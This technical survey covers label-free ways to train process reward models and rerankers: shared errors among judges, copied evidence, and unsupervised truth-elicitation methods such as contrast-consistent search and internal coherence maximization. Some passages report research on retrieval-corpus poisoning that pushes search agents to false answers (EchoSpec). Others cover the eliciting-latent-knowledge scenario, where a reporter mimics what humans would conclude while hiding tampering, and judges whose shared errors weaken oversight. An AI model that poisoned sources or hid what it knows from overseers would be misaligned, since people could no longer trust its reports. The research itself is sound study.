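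### One model's repeated opinions

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Researchers often test such models on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to math problems in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if any. The model must find that step or conclude that there is none. The model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero.

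Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, took their entire training signal from one language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They put a plus or a minus after each step of a solution and measured the probability the model assigned to each mark. A guess about where the first error occurred scored well if the corresponding marks had high probability. They placed about 13 solutions in one prompt, so that the marks on earlier solutions affected the probabilities of marks on later ones. They then trained an adapted copy of the same model to make guesses with a high joint score.

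The joint score could be very high if every solution was guessed to have an error in its first step, or if every solution was guessed to have no error, regardless of where the real errors were. Such guesses are consistent with one another but useless. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about 75% of the guesses in a batch are of these two kinds. They noticed the flaw while checking how well the score matched the true error positions, so gold labels seem to have informed the method's design even though none were used in training.

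The original model had an average F1 of 37.2 on ProcessBench when it scored each solution separately. Training raised this to 48.4 with the same scoring method. Gadetsky and colleagues also used labeled benchmarks to compare two ways of turning step scores into a score for the whole solution. This choice changed the average accuracy by at most one point, so it can't account for the improvement.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a model write out its reasoning before judging. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 math problems, and Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times without being given the answer. The majority verdict on each step became the training label for a smaller model. The smaller model reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 63.9 when it was trained on a single check per solution and 66.4 when the checker was given the correct final answer.

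The correct final answer isn't a gold label for the steps, so this result doesn't show that 16 checks without the answer are better than gold labels. Rahman and colleagues explain that the checker given the answer relied on it too heavily, accepting flawed steps that led to a correct answer and rejecting sound steps that led to a wrong one. That checker also appears to have checked each solution only once, so we don't know how well 16 checks with the answer would do. The 67.5 is also the best of four label-free variants on the benchmark, though two of the others also scored slightly above 66.4.

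To test the labels directly, Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand, without looking at the model's verdicts. A single check agreed with the hand labels on 76% of steps, and the majority vote of 16 checks agreed on 89%. If the 16 checks had made independent errors at the single-check rate, the majority would have been right on about 99% of steps. The checker therefore seems to repeat the same mistake on roughly a tenth of the steps, though some of these disagreements may be human errors. Running more checks with the same model would not correct these repeated mistakes, but a different source might if it doesn't tend to fail on the same steps.

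### Labels from the final answer

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a process reward model that needs no step labels but still relies on gold labels for whether each training solution's final answer is correct. The method labels every step correct if the final answer is correct, and every step wrong otherwise. To limit the damage from bad labels, the model can also assign part of its probability to a third option, "buffer", which counts as agreement with either label. Training also includes a random element, without which the model could satisfy every label by always choosing the buffer.

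The F1 was 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a model trained on automatically generated step labels for the same data. Part of this improvement came from tuning on ProcessBench itself. In tests with a fifth of the data, tripling the weight of the last step raised F1 from 34.3 to 49.1. Doubling the amount of data then lowered it to 41.7, so differences of several points may not mean much.

When the task is to rank whole solutions, the correct final answers are the gold labels that are supposed to be missing. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) also relies on these answers, although its step labels come from more varied sources. It labels the steps in 351,000 chains of reasoning about questions in cell biology, such as whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. Language models given different background information judge each step, and other models try to complete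 the argument from that point. But the judges see the true final answer, and a completed argument counts as a success only if it reaches that answer.

The shared benchmark allows a rough comparison. The table also includes results that Sun and colleagues list for two other models, one trained on human labels for every step and one with no extra training.

| Model | Source of step labels | Average F1 |
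|---|---|---|
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, probabilities of plus and minus | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, majority of its own judgments | None | 52.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | Correctness of the final answer | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, 16 checks | 65.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, 16 checks | 67.5 |

The first and fifth rows are the most informative pair. In both, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is both the only judge and the model being trained, yet the scores are almost 17 points apart. The training problems were different, but the main reason is probably that repeated written checks carry much more information than the probability of a single symbol. The model in the first row scores below the untrained model's majority judgments, though it takes much less compute to run.

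Process reward models that score better on ProcessBench don't necessarily choose better between solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had several of these models pick one of eight answers to each problem. Their own model picked a correct answer for 60.1% of problems on average, and nine models trained with labels averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. Perfect choices would have given 69.1%. They conclude that a useful model doesn't have to locate errors precisely. Another possible explanation is that this test can't distinguish good rerankers from mediocre ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and an older model, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, both scored 60.4%, although their F1 scores on ProcessBench are 56.5 and 31.5.

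The unsupervised model helped more when the answers came from a very weak model, because the most frequent answer from stronger models was already a good choice. The average accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 14.6% with one answer to 31.7% with 256, and the best way of using the scores beat majority voting by 6.9 points.

### A second model as the source

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) comes closer to using an outside source. One language model answers a question, and if a second model assigns low probability to the answer's words, the answer is more likely to be wrong. This signal needs no training or gold labels. Gorbett and Jana use AUC to measure how well it separates wrong answers from correct ones.

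On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the second model's surprise reached an average AUC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the first model's uncertainty. On grade-school math, the difference was small (0.623 against 0.584). On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's uncertainty did better, at 0.779 against 0.750.

The choice of the second model matters. When OLMo-7B answered MMLU questions, its own uncertainty was no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.503, but surprise from Qwen-7B reached 0.896. Across all pairs on MMLU, the result was almost unrelated to how much more accurate the second model was. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident mistakes. On trivia questions with a supporting text, however, a clearly better second model helped. When Qwen-7B scored Mistral-7B's answers to those questions, the AUC was 0.42, worse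 than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 0.847. The two models were almost equally accurate and probably lacked the same knowledge.

The results also depend on whether the second model sees the first model's answer before reaching its own conclusion. On the math problems, asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct gave an AUC of 0.603, while having it solve the problem itself and comparing the two answers gave 0.898. The second method takes more compute, but it provides the best support in these experiments for withholding evidence. A convincing wrong answer may mislead a judge that reads it first, but a source that reaches its own conclusion can contradict it.

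These results don't yet show that the signal would work as a training target for a reranker. Each question had only one answer, so the AUC compares answers to different questions. A signal can score well on this test by tracking question difficulty, which doesn't help a reranker choose between two answers to the same question. The second model was also always at least as accurate overall as the first. The best signal differed between benchmarks, so an engineer without gold labels would not know which one to trust on a new task.

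### Agreement and accuracy on eye charts

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, tested whether agreement can show which models are accurate. They gave seven eye charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their ordinary chat interfaces. Six of the charts consisted of the letter E turned in different directions, and the models had to report each letter's direction. Each model ran in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, giving eight combinations.

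Their accuracy ranged from 43.0% to 97.0%. For each letter, Wasif and colleagues took the most common answer across all models, modes and human operators as the consensus. The correlation between a combination's agreement with this consensus and its accuracy was 0.998:

| Model and mode | Agreement with consensus | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, fast | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Grok, fast | 67.7% | 64.1% |
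| Gemini, fast | 44.2% | 43.0% |

The consensus used no gold labels, but the correlation mostly shows that the consensus was right on these charts, because a model's agreement with a consensus that is right about every letter is the same as its accuracy. There were only a few different charts, and on four of them all 61 letters pointed the same way, so the study's 50,420 judgments cover very few distinct problems. Each model's answers also counted toward the consensus used to judge it, which slightly raises the agreement.

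A model's agreement with itself was a poor predictor of its accuracy. In fast mode, Gemini gave all the letters on a uniform chart the same direction in 96% of trials, yet it was the least accurate of the eight combinations. Taking the majority of 16 answers from such a model would have changed the result very little.

Wasif and colleagues warn that the consensus would be misleading if the models shared a bias. They didn't observe such a failure, but they point to the chart on which every letter faces right. Several models tend to answer "right" when they are unsure, so the consensus there could be correct for the wrong reason.

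On the chart with upward-facing letters, Claude and Gemini got every letter wrong in fast mode. The consensus still held because GPT and Grok mostly read the chart correctly, while Claude tended to answer "down" and Gemini "right". Wrong votes can split like this when there are four possible answers, but not when sources can only support or refute a candidate, because any two sources that are wrong about it give the same vote.

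## When the sources share errors

If two sources tend to be wrong about the same candidates, the visible evidence partly predicts the held-out source's mistakes, and a reranker trained on its votes learns to repeat them. Conditional independence ruled this out by keeping the source's support rates, s and f, constant. Without that assumption, both rates can depend on the visible evidence x, and the probability that the source supports a candidate becomes

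q(x) = f(x) + (s(x) − f(x))·η(x)

where η(x) is still the probability that the candidate is correct. A candidate can now get a high score because it is probably correct, or because the source tends to support candidates like it whether or not they are correct. Here is an ordinary candidate next to a popular misconception:

| Candidate | η | s | f | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.620 |
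| Popular misconception | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.775 |

The reranker puts the misconception first, although it is less than half as likely to be correct. Checking whether the source is better than chance would not reveal the problem, because s is greater than f in both rows. With the other numbers fixed, the order reverses once the source supports more than about 48% of wrong candidates of the popular kind.

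Error rates can vary between candidates without making the ranking wrong. If the source makes most of its errors on candidates with mixed evidence, q can still rise with η throughout, which keeps the order correct.

### More data and better models

Predicting q minimizes the model's loss, so training pushes the model toward the reversal. With only 10 votes on each kind of candidate in the table, the ordinary kind would still come out ahead by chance about 23% of the time (counting a tie as half). With 100 votes on each, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

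A more capable model can make the ranking worse too. Suppose that half of all candidates are popular, and that the evidence is strong (η = 0.7) for half of the popular candidates and half of the others, and weak (η = 0.3) for the rest. With the support rates from the first table, the source supports them this often:

| Visible evidence | Ordinary candidate | Popular candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.62 | 0.875 |
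| Weak | 0.38 | 0.775 |

A small model that does not use popularity can learn only the average of each row, 0.75 for strong evidence and 0.58 for weak, and so ranks them correctly. A larger model that uses popularity learns all four numbers and ranks popular candidates with weak evidence above ordinary ones with strong evidence.

| Model | AUC measured on the votes | AUC measured on correctness |
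|---|---|---|
| Overlooks popularity | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Uses popularity | 0.73 | 0.60 |

An engineer who has only the votes would choose the larger model, and it would still appear better no matter how many new votes the engineer collected from the same source.

### Copied evidence

Claims often become popular because sources copy them. Bayes' rule shows how much copying should reduce our confidence. When several independent sources support a candidate, the odds that it is correct are the prior odds multiplied by each source's likelihood ratio, s/f. *Constructing Structured Decision Sources for Consensus-Based Pseudo-Label Learning* (Wang, 2026) uses this formula to explain why agreement between models is valuable, but only as intuition, because the models in that study share their data and training process.

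Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being correct, or odds of 0.25, and three sources each have s = 0.6 and f = 0.2, for a likelihood ratio of 3. If the sources are independent and all support the candidate, the odds become 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, a probability of 87%. If sources 2 and 3 copy source 1, their support adds nothing, and the odds become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%.

| How sources 2 and 3 vote | Probability that the candidate is correct |
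|---|---|
| Independently | 87% |
| Copying source 1 half of the time | 57% |
| Always copying source 1 | 43% |

The middle row shows that occasional copying is enough to cause most of the damage. Once source 1 has supported a candidate, a source that copies it half of the time supports that candidate with probability 0.8 if the candidate is correct and 0.6 if it is wrong, so the second source's support has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 instead of 3. Someone who didn't know about the copying would still report 87%. Estimating the sources' reliability from their agreement wouldn't help, because copying inflates those estimates too.

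In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how repeated claims affect search agents, language models that decide what to look up and when to stop searching. They used 1,114 questions that take several steps to answer from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they wrote a short false claim and added up to eight paraphrases of it to the collection, leaving the passage with the correct answer in place.

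One false passage changed 29% to 48% of previously correct answers to the false answer in the passage, depending on the model, and eight false passages changed 58% to 73%. Larger models were no more resistant. Eight passages changed 61% of these answers for a model with 7 billion parameters and 63% for one with 32 billion. These percentages cover only the questions that a model answered correctly at first, which were 17% to 26% of all questions in the main comparison.

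Yang and colleagues also added eight paraphrases of the *correct* answer, using the same text as the false version with only the answer changed. This raised accuracy to between 48% and 57%, while the false version lowered it to between 5% and 9%. The agents tended to follow a repeated claim whether it was true or false, so repetition raises both s and f.

The copies worked mainly by crowding out the original passage. Each search returned three passages, and an agent could search at most four times. The three agents that Yang and colleagues examined closely found the original in 53–72% of cases when one false passage was added, but in only 20–31% when eight were added. When agents found the original, they gave the false answer in 25–34% of cases with eight copies, about as often as with one. They gave it in 70–85% of the cases where they missed the original. Part of this difference may arise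 because the original is easier to find for easier questions, but it suggests that removing duplicates from the search results is too late. An engineer should merge the copies in the collection itself, before a retriever fills the reranker's input with them.

Yang and colleagues trained a more resistant agent, which gave the false answer in 29% to 31% of cases with eight copies. However, they relied on gold labels to train it, rewarding the right answer to each question in each altered version of the collection.

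### Famous genes

In genetics, the popular candidates are claims about famous genes. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) found that databases contain far more information about some genes than others, and that researchers tend to study richly annotated genes instead of those with the strongest molecular data. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, genome-wide experiments routinely find little-known genes, but researchers tend to drop them before reporting the results. Papers on human genes are still mostly about genes that already had many publications before 2003.

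This attention can raise the false-support rate even if no one copies. Suppose a study of a false claim has a 5% chance of supporting it by accident, and journals print only the studies that find support. If one laboratory tests the claim, there is a 5% chance that the published text will support it. If 20 laboratories test it independently, the chance rises to 64%. f is then much higher in the published text for famous genes, although each study is just as reliable.

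Hiding gene names and publication records may not stop a reranker from using how well studied a gene is. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, accurately predicted how many papers each gene has from a few of its chemical, physical and biological properties and what was known about related genes in other species. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* adds that neglected genes tend to have arisen more recently in evolution and to be active in fewer tissues. Such features are natural inputs for a gene reranker. Removing them all would also remove real evidence, because a gene active in the diseased tissue is more likely to matter.

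Comparing opposite claims about the same gene cancels the effect of fame, but not a mistake about direction that the sources share. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, studied 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. When at least two papers supported a claim, 94% of the published findings about it agreed on the direction. They checked all the claims against a large set of automated experiments, whose results no journal had filtered. The experiments matched the published direction for 55.6% of the claims, compared with 50.3% expected by chance.

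The automated experiments are noisy, so this doesn't mean that nearly half of the literature is wrong. The match rate was 60.4% where an experiment gave a consistent effect across cell types and doses. But two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% if they did not, and noise in the experiments can't explain that difference because the comparison uses only the papers. Some of the extra agreement may come from authors repeating the same methods under the same conditions, and if those methods are flawed, the papers share the error.

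### Disagreement with a consensus

Without gold labels, an engineer may be tempted to choose between models by how often each one disagrees with the majority. Nikolaou shows exactly what this measures when there are only two possible answers. A model disagrees with the consensus when one of them is right and the other is wrong. Candidates on which both are wrong count toward the model's error and toward the consensus's error, but produce no disagreement, so we have to subtract them twice:

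disagreement = own error + consensus error − 2 × shared error

Nikolaou counts errors relative to the best possible classifier, but the same counting works for errors relative to correctness. It can make the worse of two models look better:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Own error | 20% | 12% |
| Consensus error | 15% | 15% |
| Shared error | 12% | 2% |
| Disagreement with consensus | 11% | 23% |

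Model A makes more mistakes than model B, but it shares most of them with the consensus. If both models' errors were independent of the consensus's errors, the shared errors would be 3% for A and 1.8% for B. A would then disagree with the consensus 29% of the time and B 23%, which would rank them correctly. In general, the worse model looks better when the extra error it shares with the consensus is more than half of its extra total error. Here A has 8 points more total error and 10 points more shared error.

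The formula still holds if we replace the consensus with the held-out source. The rerankers that match this source's votes most closely may therefore be the best at reproducing its mistakes, as the larger model was in the popularity example.

Nikolaou also proves that the error rate of the model that disagrees least with the consensus exceeds the best model's by at most twice the consensus error. If the consensus is wrong 15% of the time, this allows a gap of 30 percentage points, so the bound is reassuring only when the consensus is very accurate. The consensus can be wrong on an example only if at least half of the voters are, so its error rate is at most twice the voters' average. Errors therefore do little harm when many voters make different ones, but the consensus can be less accurate than a typical voter if a majority make the same ones.

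To reduce the influence of near-copies, Nikolaou groups models that disagree on only about 5% of cases and gives each group one vote. Models that differ on many candidates but share one misconception would still get separate votes.

Models trained on the same votes can share errors even if they have nothing else in common. For example, if several well-trained models all accept candidates that score above 0.5, they can all accept the same candidates that are probably wrong, which is the mistake described earlier.

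### How often language models err together

Language models are the easiest sources to add, so researchers have measured their shared errors in some detail. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

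Using models from different companies helped little. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the rate at which two models gave the same answer when both were wrong by about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by about 13 points. Some of that 13-point rise may be due to errors in the answer key, because good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. But Kim and colleagues also found a pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions both got wrong.

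Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. They then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The effect shrank but did not disappear when they controlled for accuracy.

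In another experiment, closer to training a reranker on votes, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two differed more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests taking held-out votes from a model unlike the reranker. That may become harder, because Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models get more capable.

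Recent measurements show that additional models may contribute little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority opinion of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges.

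The majority vote was right on 72% of items, 22 points below the prediction for independent judges. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of that gap, depending on how finely Kohli divided the items. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of it, even with access to the reference answers. But people disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

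A standard formula turns the average correlation between judges' errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent judges: n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Hossain and colleagues applied it to several panels, and Kohli used the same formula:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
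| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude, Grok and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 independent ones. The formula behind this figure describes the uncertainty in the panel's average error rate and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. A more direct measure is how often the judges make the same error. GPT, Claude and Grok all did so 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

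### How far variety helps

The usual reply is that the engineer should choose more varied sources. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. The remaining correlation is high, but the reduction was enough to improve the selection of answers. In a test on 30 math contest problems, two methods chose from the same 12 answers to each problem, all from one model. Choosing the most common answer was correct for 36.7% of the problems, while choosing the answer favored by four models from different families was correct for 56.7%, the highest score possible with those answers.

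The benefit depends heavily on the kind of question:

| Benchmark | All four models gave the same wrong answer | Correct when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The GPQA figure rests on only about 26 unanimous answers, and the models' overall accuracy there was far below what such models usually achieve. But the pattern makes sense, because models that make different mistakes rarely agree on a math problem, which has countless wrong answers, and are more likely to agree on a multiple-choice question, which has only a few. Liu also found unanimous errors on GPQA that came from a shared convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

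Variety should help less when sources can only support or refute a candidate, because wrong votes can't split among different answers as they did on the eye charts. If four such sources are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, a formula from Liu implies that all four will be wrong on 6.4% of candidates, compared with 0.16% if they were independent. This may be why Kohli's panel, which had only three possible answers, scored about the same as its best member on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly worse on a similar one (77.7% against 84.2%).

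Combining strong and weak models varies the errors more than combining models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was 0.07. The six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

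A weak source with unrelated errors may still be a better training target than a more accurate source with shared errors. By the earlier rule that the number of votes needed grows as 1/(s − f)², a judge that is right 66% of the time needs about seven times as many votes as one that is right 92% of the time. The engineer can collect more votes to make up for lower accuracy, but more votes only reinforce a shared error. Low correlation between judges does not guarantee full conditional independence, though, because the weak source's errors may still depend on something in the reranker's input.

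Engineers can also try to make the sources more varied. On three networks of scientific papers, Wang varied how each model grouped similar papers and how much it relied on neighboring ones. The labels on which these models agreed were 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than labels from ordinary models that differed only in their random starting points. But models trained on the better labels weren't always more accurate, and Wang doesn't show that the sources' errors were independent.

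In science, Danchev and colleagues provide direct evidence that independence between research groups matters. They studied 2,493 drug–gene claims that several papers supported and that had a consistent effect in the automated experiments. The odds that an experiment matched the published direction were about six times as high for claims whose papers had the least author overlap as for those with the most. When a few scientists dominated the research on a claim, even a widely supported claim had about the same predicted chance of matching the experiments as a claim from a single paper. The data are observational, and groups with different authors also tended to use different methods and cite different earlier work, so we can't tell which kind of independence matters most.

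## Reporting what is true or reporting what the sources say

Shared errors mislead a reranker by putting predictable mistakes into its training votes. Even with every mistaken vote removed, the reranker could learn to predict what its sources say rather than what is true. Suppose the held-out source is published text, and the papers are right about all 1,000 training candidates. One function estimates whether a candidate is correct, and another predicts the vote it would get from published papers. Both fit the training votes perfectly, so they have the same training loss. If papers would be wrong about 50 of the next 500 candidates, the second function gets all 50 wrong, while the first can still get them right.

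The earlier proof implies that the two functions rank new candidates in the same order if conditional independence also holds for those candidates. The rankings can differ only where the visible evidence makes the source's mistakes predictable, for example because a false claim concerns a famous gene. The training data may contain few such candidates, but the function that predicts the source fits them better because it also predicts the mistaken votes.

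### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with a thought experiment about an AI system that operates a vault's devices to protect a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage looks the same. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

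People can supply reliable answers only for scenes they understand, and two kinds of reporter fit those answers. The direct translator converts the predictor's account of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The two agree in simple scenes. When the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the direct translator reports it and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the labelers ever make a mistake, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

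Better labels help only partly. The person who operates the vault could try to fool an observer and then label the scene. Suppose a person could find 100 flaws in the camera software. The operator exploits one, and the observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the label wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws, still matches the labels. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach the labelers more, but the reporter could then simulate the better-informed labelers.

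Another proposal, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters during training if their answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator's answers depend only on the video and the actions. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video, then describe that situation. Its answers would vary a lot without becoming more accurate.

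This doesn't mean that training will usually produce a human simulator, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. They even find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer.

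A held-out source is also harder to simulate than the labelers in the vault. The labelers see only what the reporter also has access to, so a simulator can in principle match them exactly. A drug trial has its own data, so if the visible evidence doesn't predict the trial's mistakes, the best simulation of it is an estimate of correctness on a different scale.

### Which function training finds

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) provide some direct evidence in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*. They trained ten open-weight language models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether their answer would be correct. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains, it instead tracked consistency, or how strongly a model's answers concentrate on one option. A model that keeps giving the same wrong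 answer there would therefore be confident in it. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to other datasets, while accuracy tracking developed later and stayed limited to questions close to the training data.

This result is discouraging for rerankers because these models learned from records of their actual accuracy and still fell back on agreement when the questions changed. A reranker trained on drug trials has votes only for candidates that somebody chose to test, but the engineer wants to rank the untested ones. The parallel isn't exact, because a model that predicts its own accuracy can always use its own consistency as a cue, while a reranker judges other people's claims from outside evidence.

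### Contrast-consistent search

Some researchers have tried to do without sources and find the truth inside a language model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It writes each yes-or-no question out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the model's internal activations for both. A probe, here a simple linear formula, turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version, the loss is

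(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. CCS also subtracts the average activation of all "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the last word.

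Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for their preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS seemed to have found something closer to the truth than the model's own answers.

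The loss doesn't specify which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better score, which requires gold labels. Estimates of reliability from agreement have the same mirror-image ambiguity.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss isn't specific to truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal, let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. If the probe outputs h for the "yes" version and 1 − h for the "no" version, the two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe that detects animals therefore has the same loss as one that detects truth perfectly. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, for any probe and any other way of sorting the questions,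 there is a probe that sorts them that way and has exactly the same loss.

These proofs show that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distractions in the input and ran 50 probes per method, each with a different random start. The main results come from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters:

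| What they added | Result |
|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" at random after each movie review | Accuracy on the review's sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Many CCS probes detected the added word with 100% accuracy. |
| A sentence giving the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies | Probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. |
| Examples in which Alice misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism | Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for company texts. |

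Two other unsupervised methods, which look for the main direction of variation or for clusters in the activations, failed the first two tests in the same way but still mostly identified the topic correctly in the third. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the second test, which weren't tracking the review's sentiment, may not have represented Alice's opinion either. They may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt.

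Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model contains so few truth-like features that a person could check them all and pick the right one. They argue that a model predicts internet text better if it represents what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each such set of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth.

Probes trained on gold labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the information was there. Training on held-out votes falls between the two. A word added at random can't mislead the reranker, because the word doesn't predict the votes. If half of the candidates are correct, a source with s = 0.8 and f = 0.3 supports 55% of them whether the added word is "Banana" or "Shed". But an opinion that the source tends to share does predict its votes, so training rewards the reranker for learning it.

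### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels instead of a probe. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each possible set the score

U = α·P − I

P measures how well a pretrained language model predicts each label after seeing all the other labeled examples, as the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the labels. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem both labeled correct. α sets the balance between P and I.

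Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the second is the reverse. The other two make the same comparison between writing correct code and cheating on tests. Opposite claims must get opposite labels. The model can easily predict "honesty is more harmless" from "correct code is more harmless", so the highest-scoring set labels both true. Labeling both false would be just as consistent, but the model assigns it a lower probability because of what it has learned about the word "harmless". ICM thus uses the pretrained model to choose between the two labelings, while CCS needs gold labels to do so.

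The number of possible label sets is far too large to try them all. ICM starts with a few random labels, often eight, and adds or revises one example at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less and less often as the search continues. Wen and colleagues then trained a model on the resulting labels and compared its accuracy with training on labels from people or answer keys:

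| Task | Human or gold labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Rejecting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
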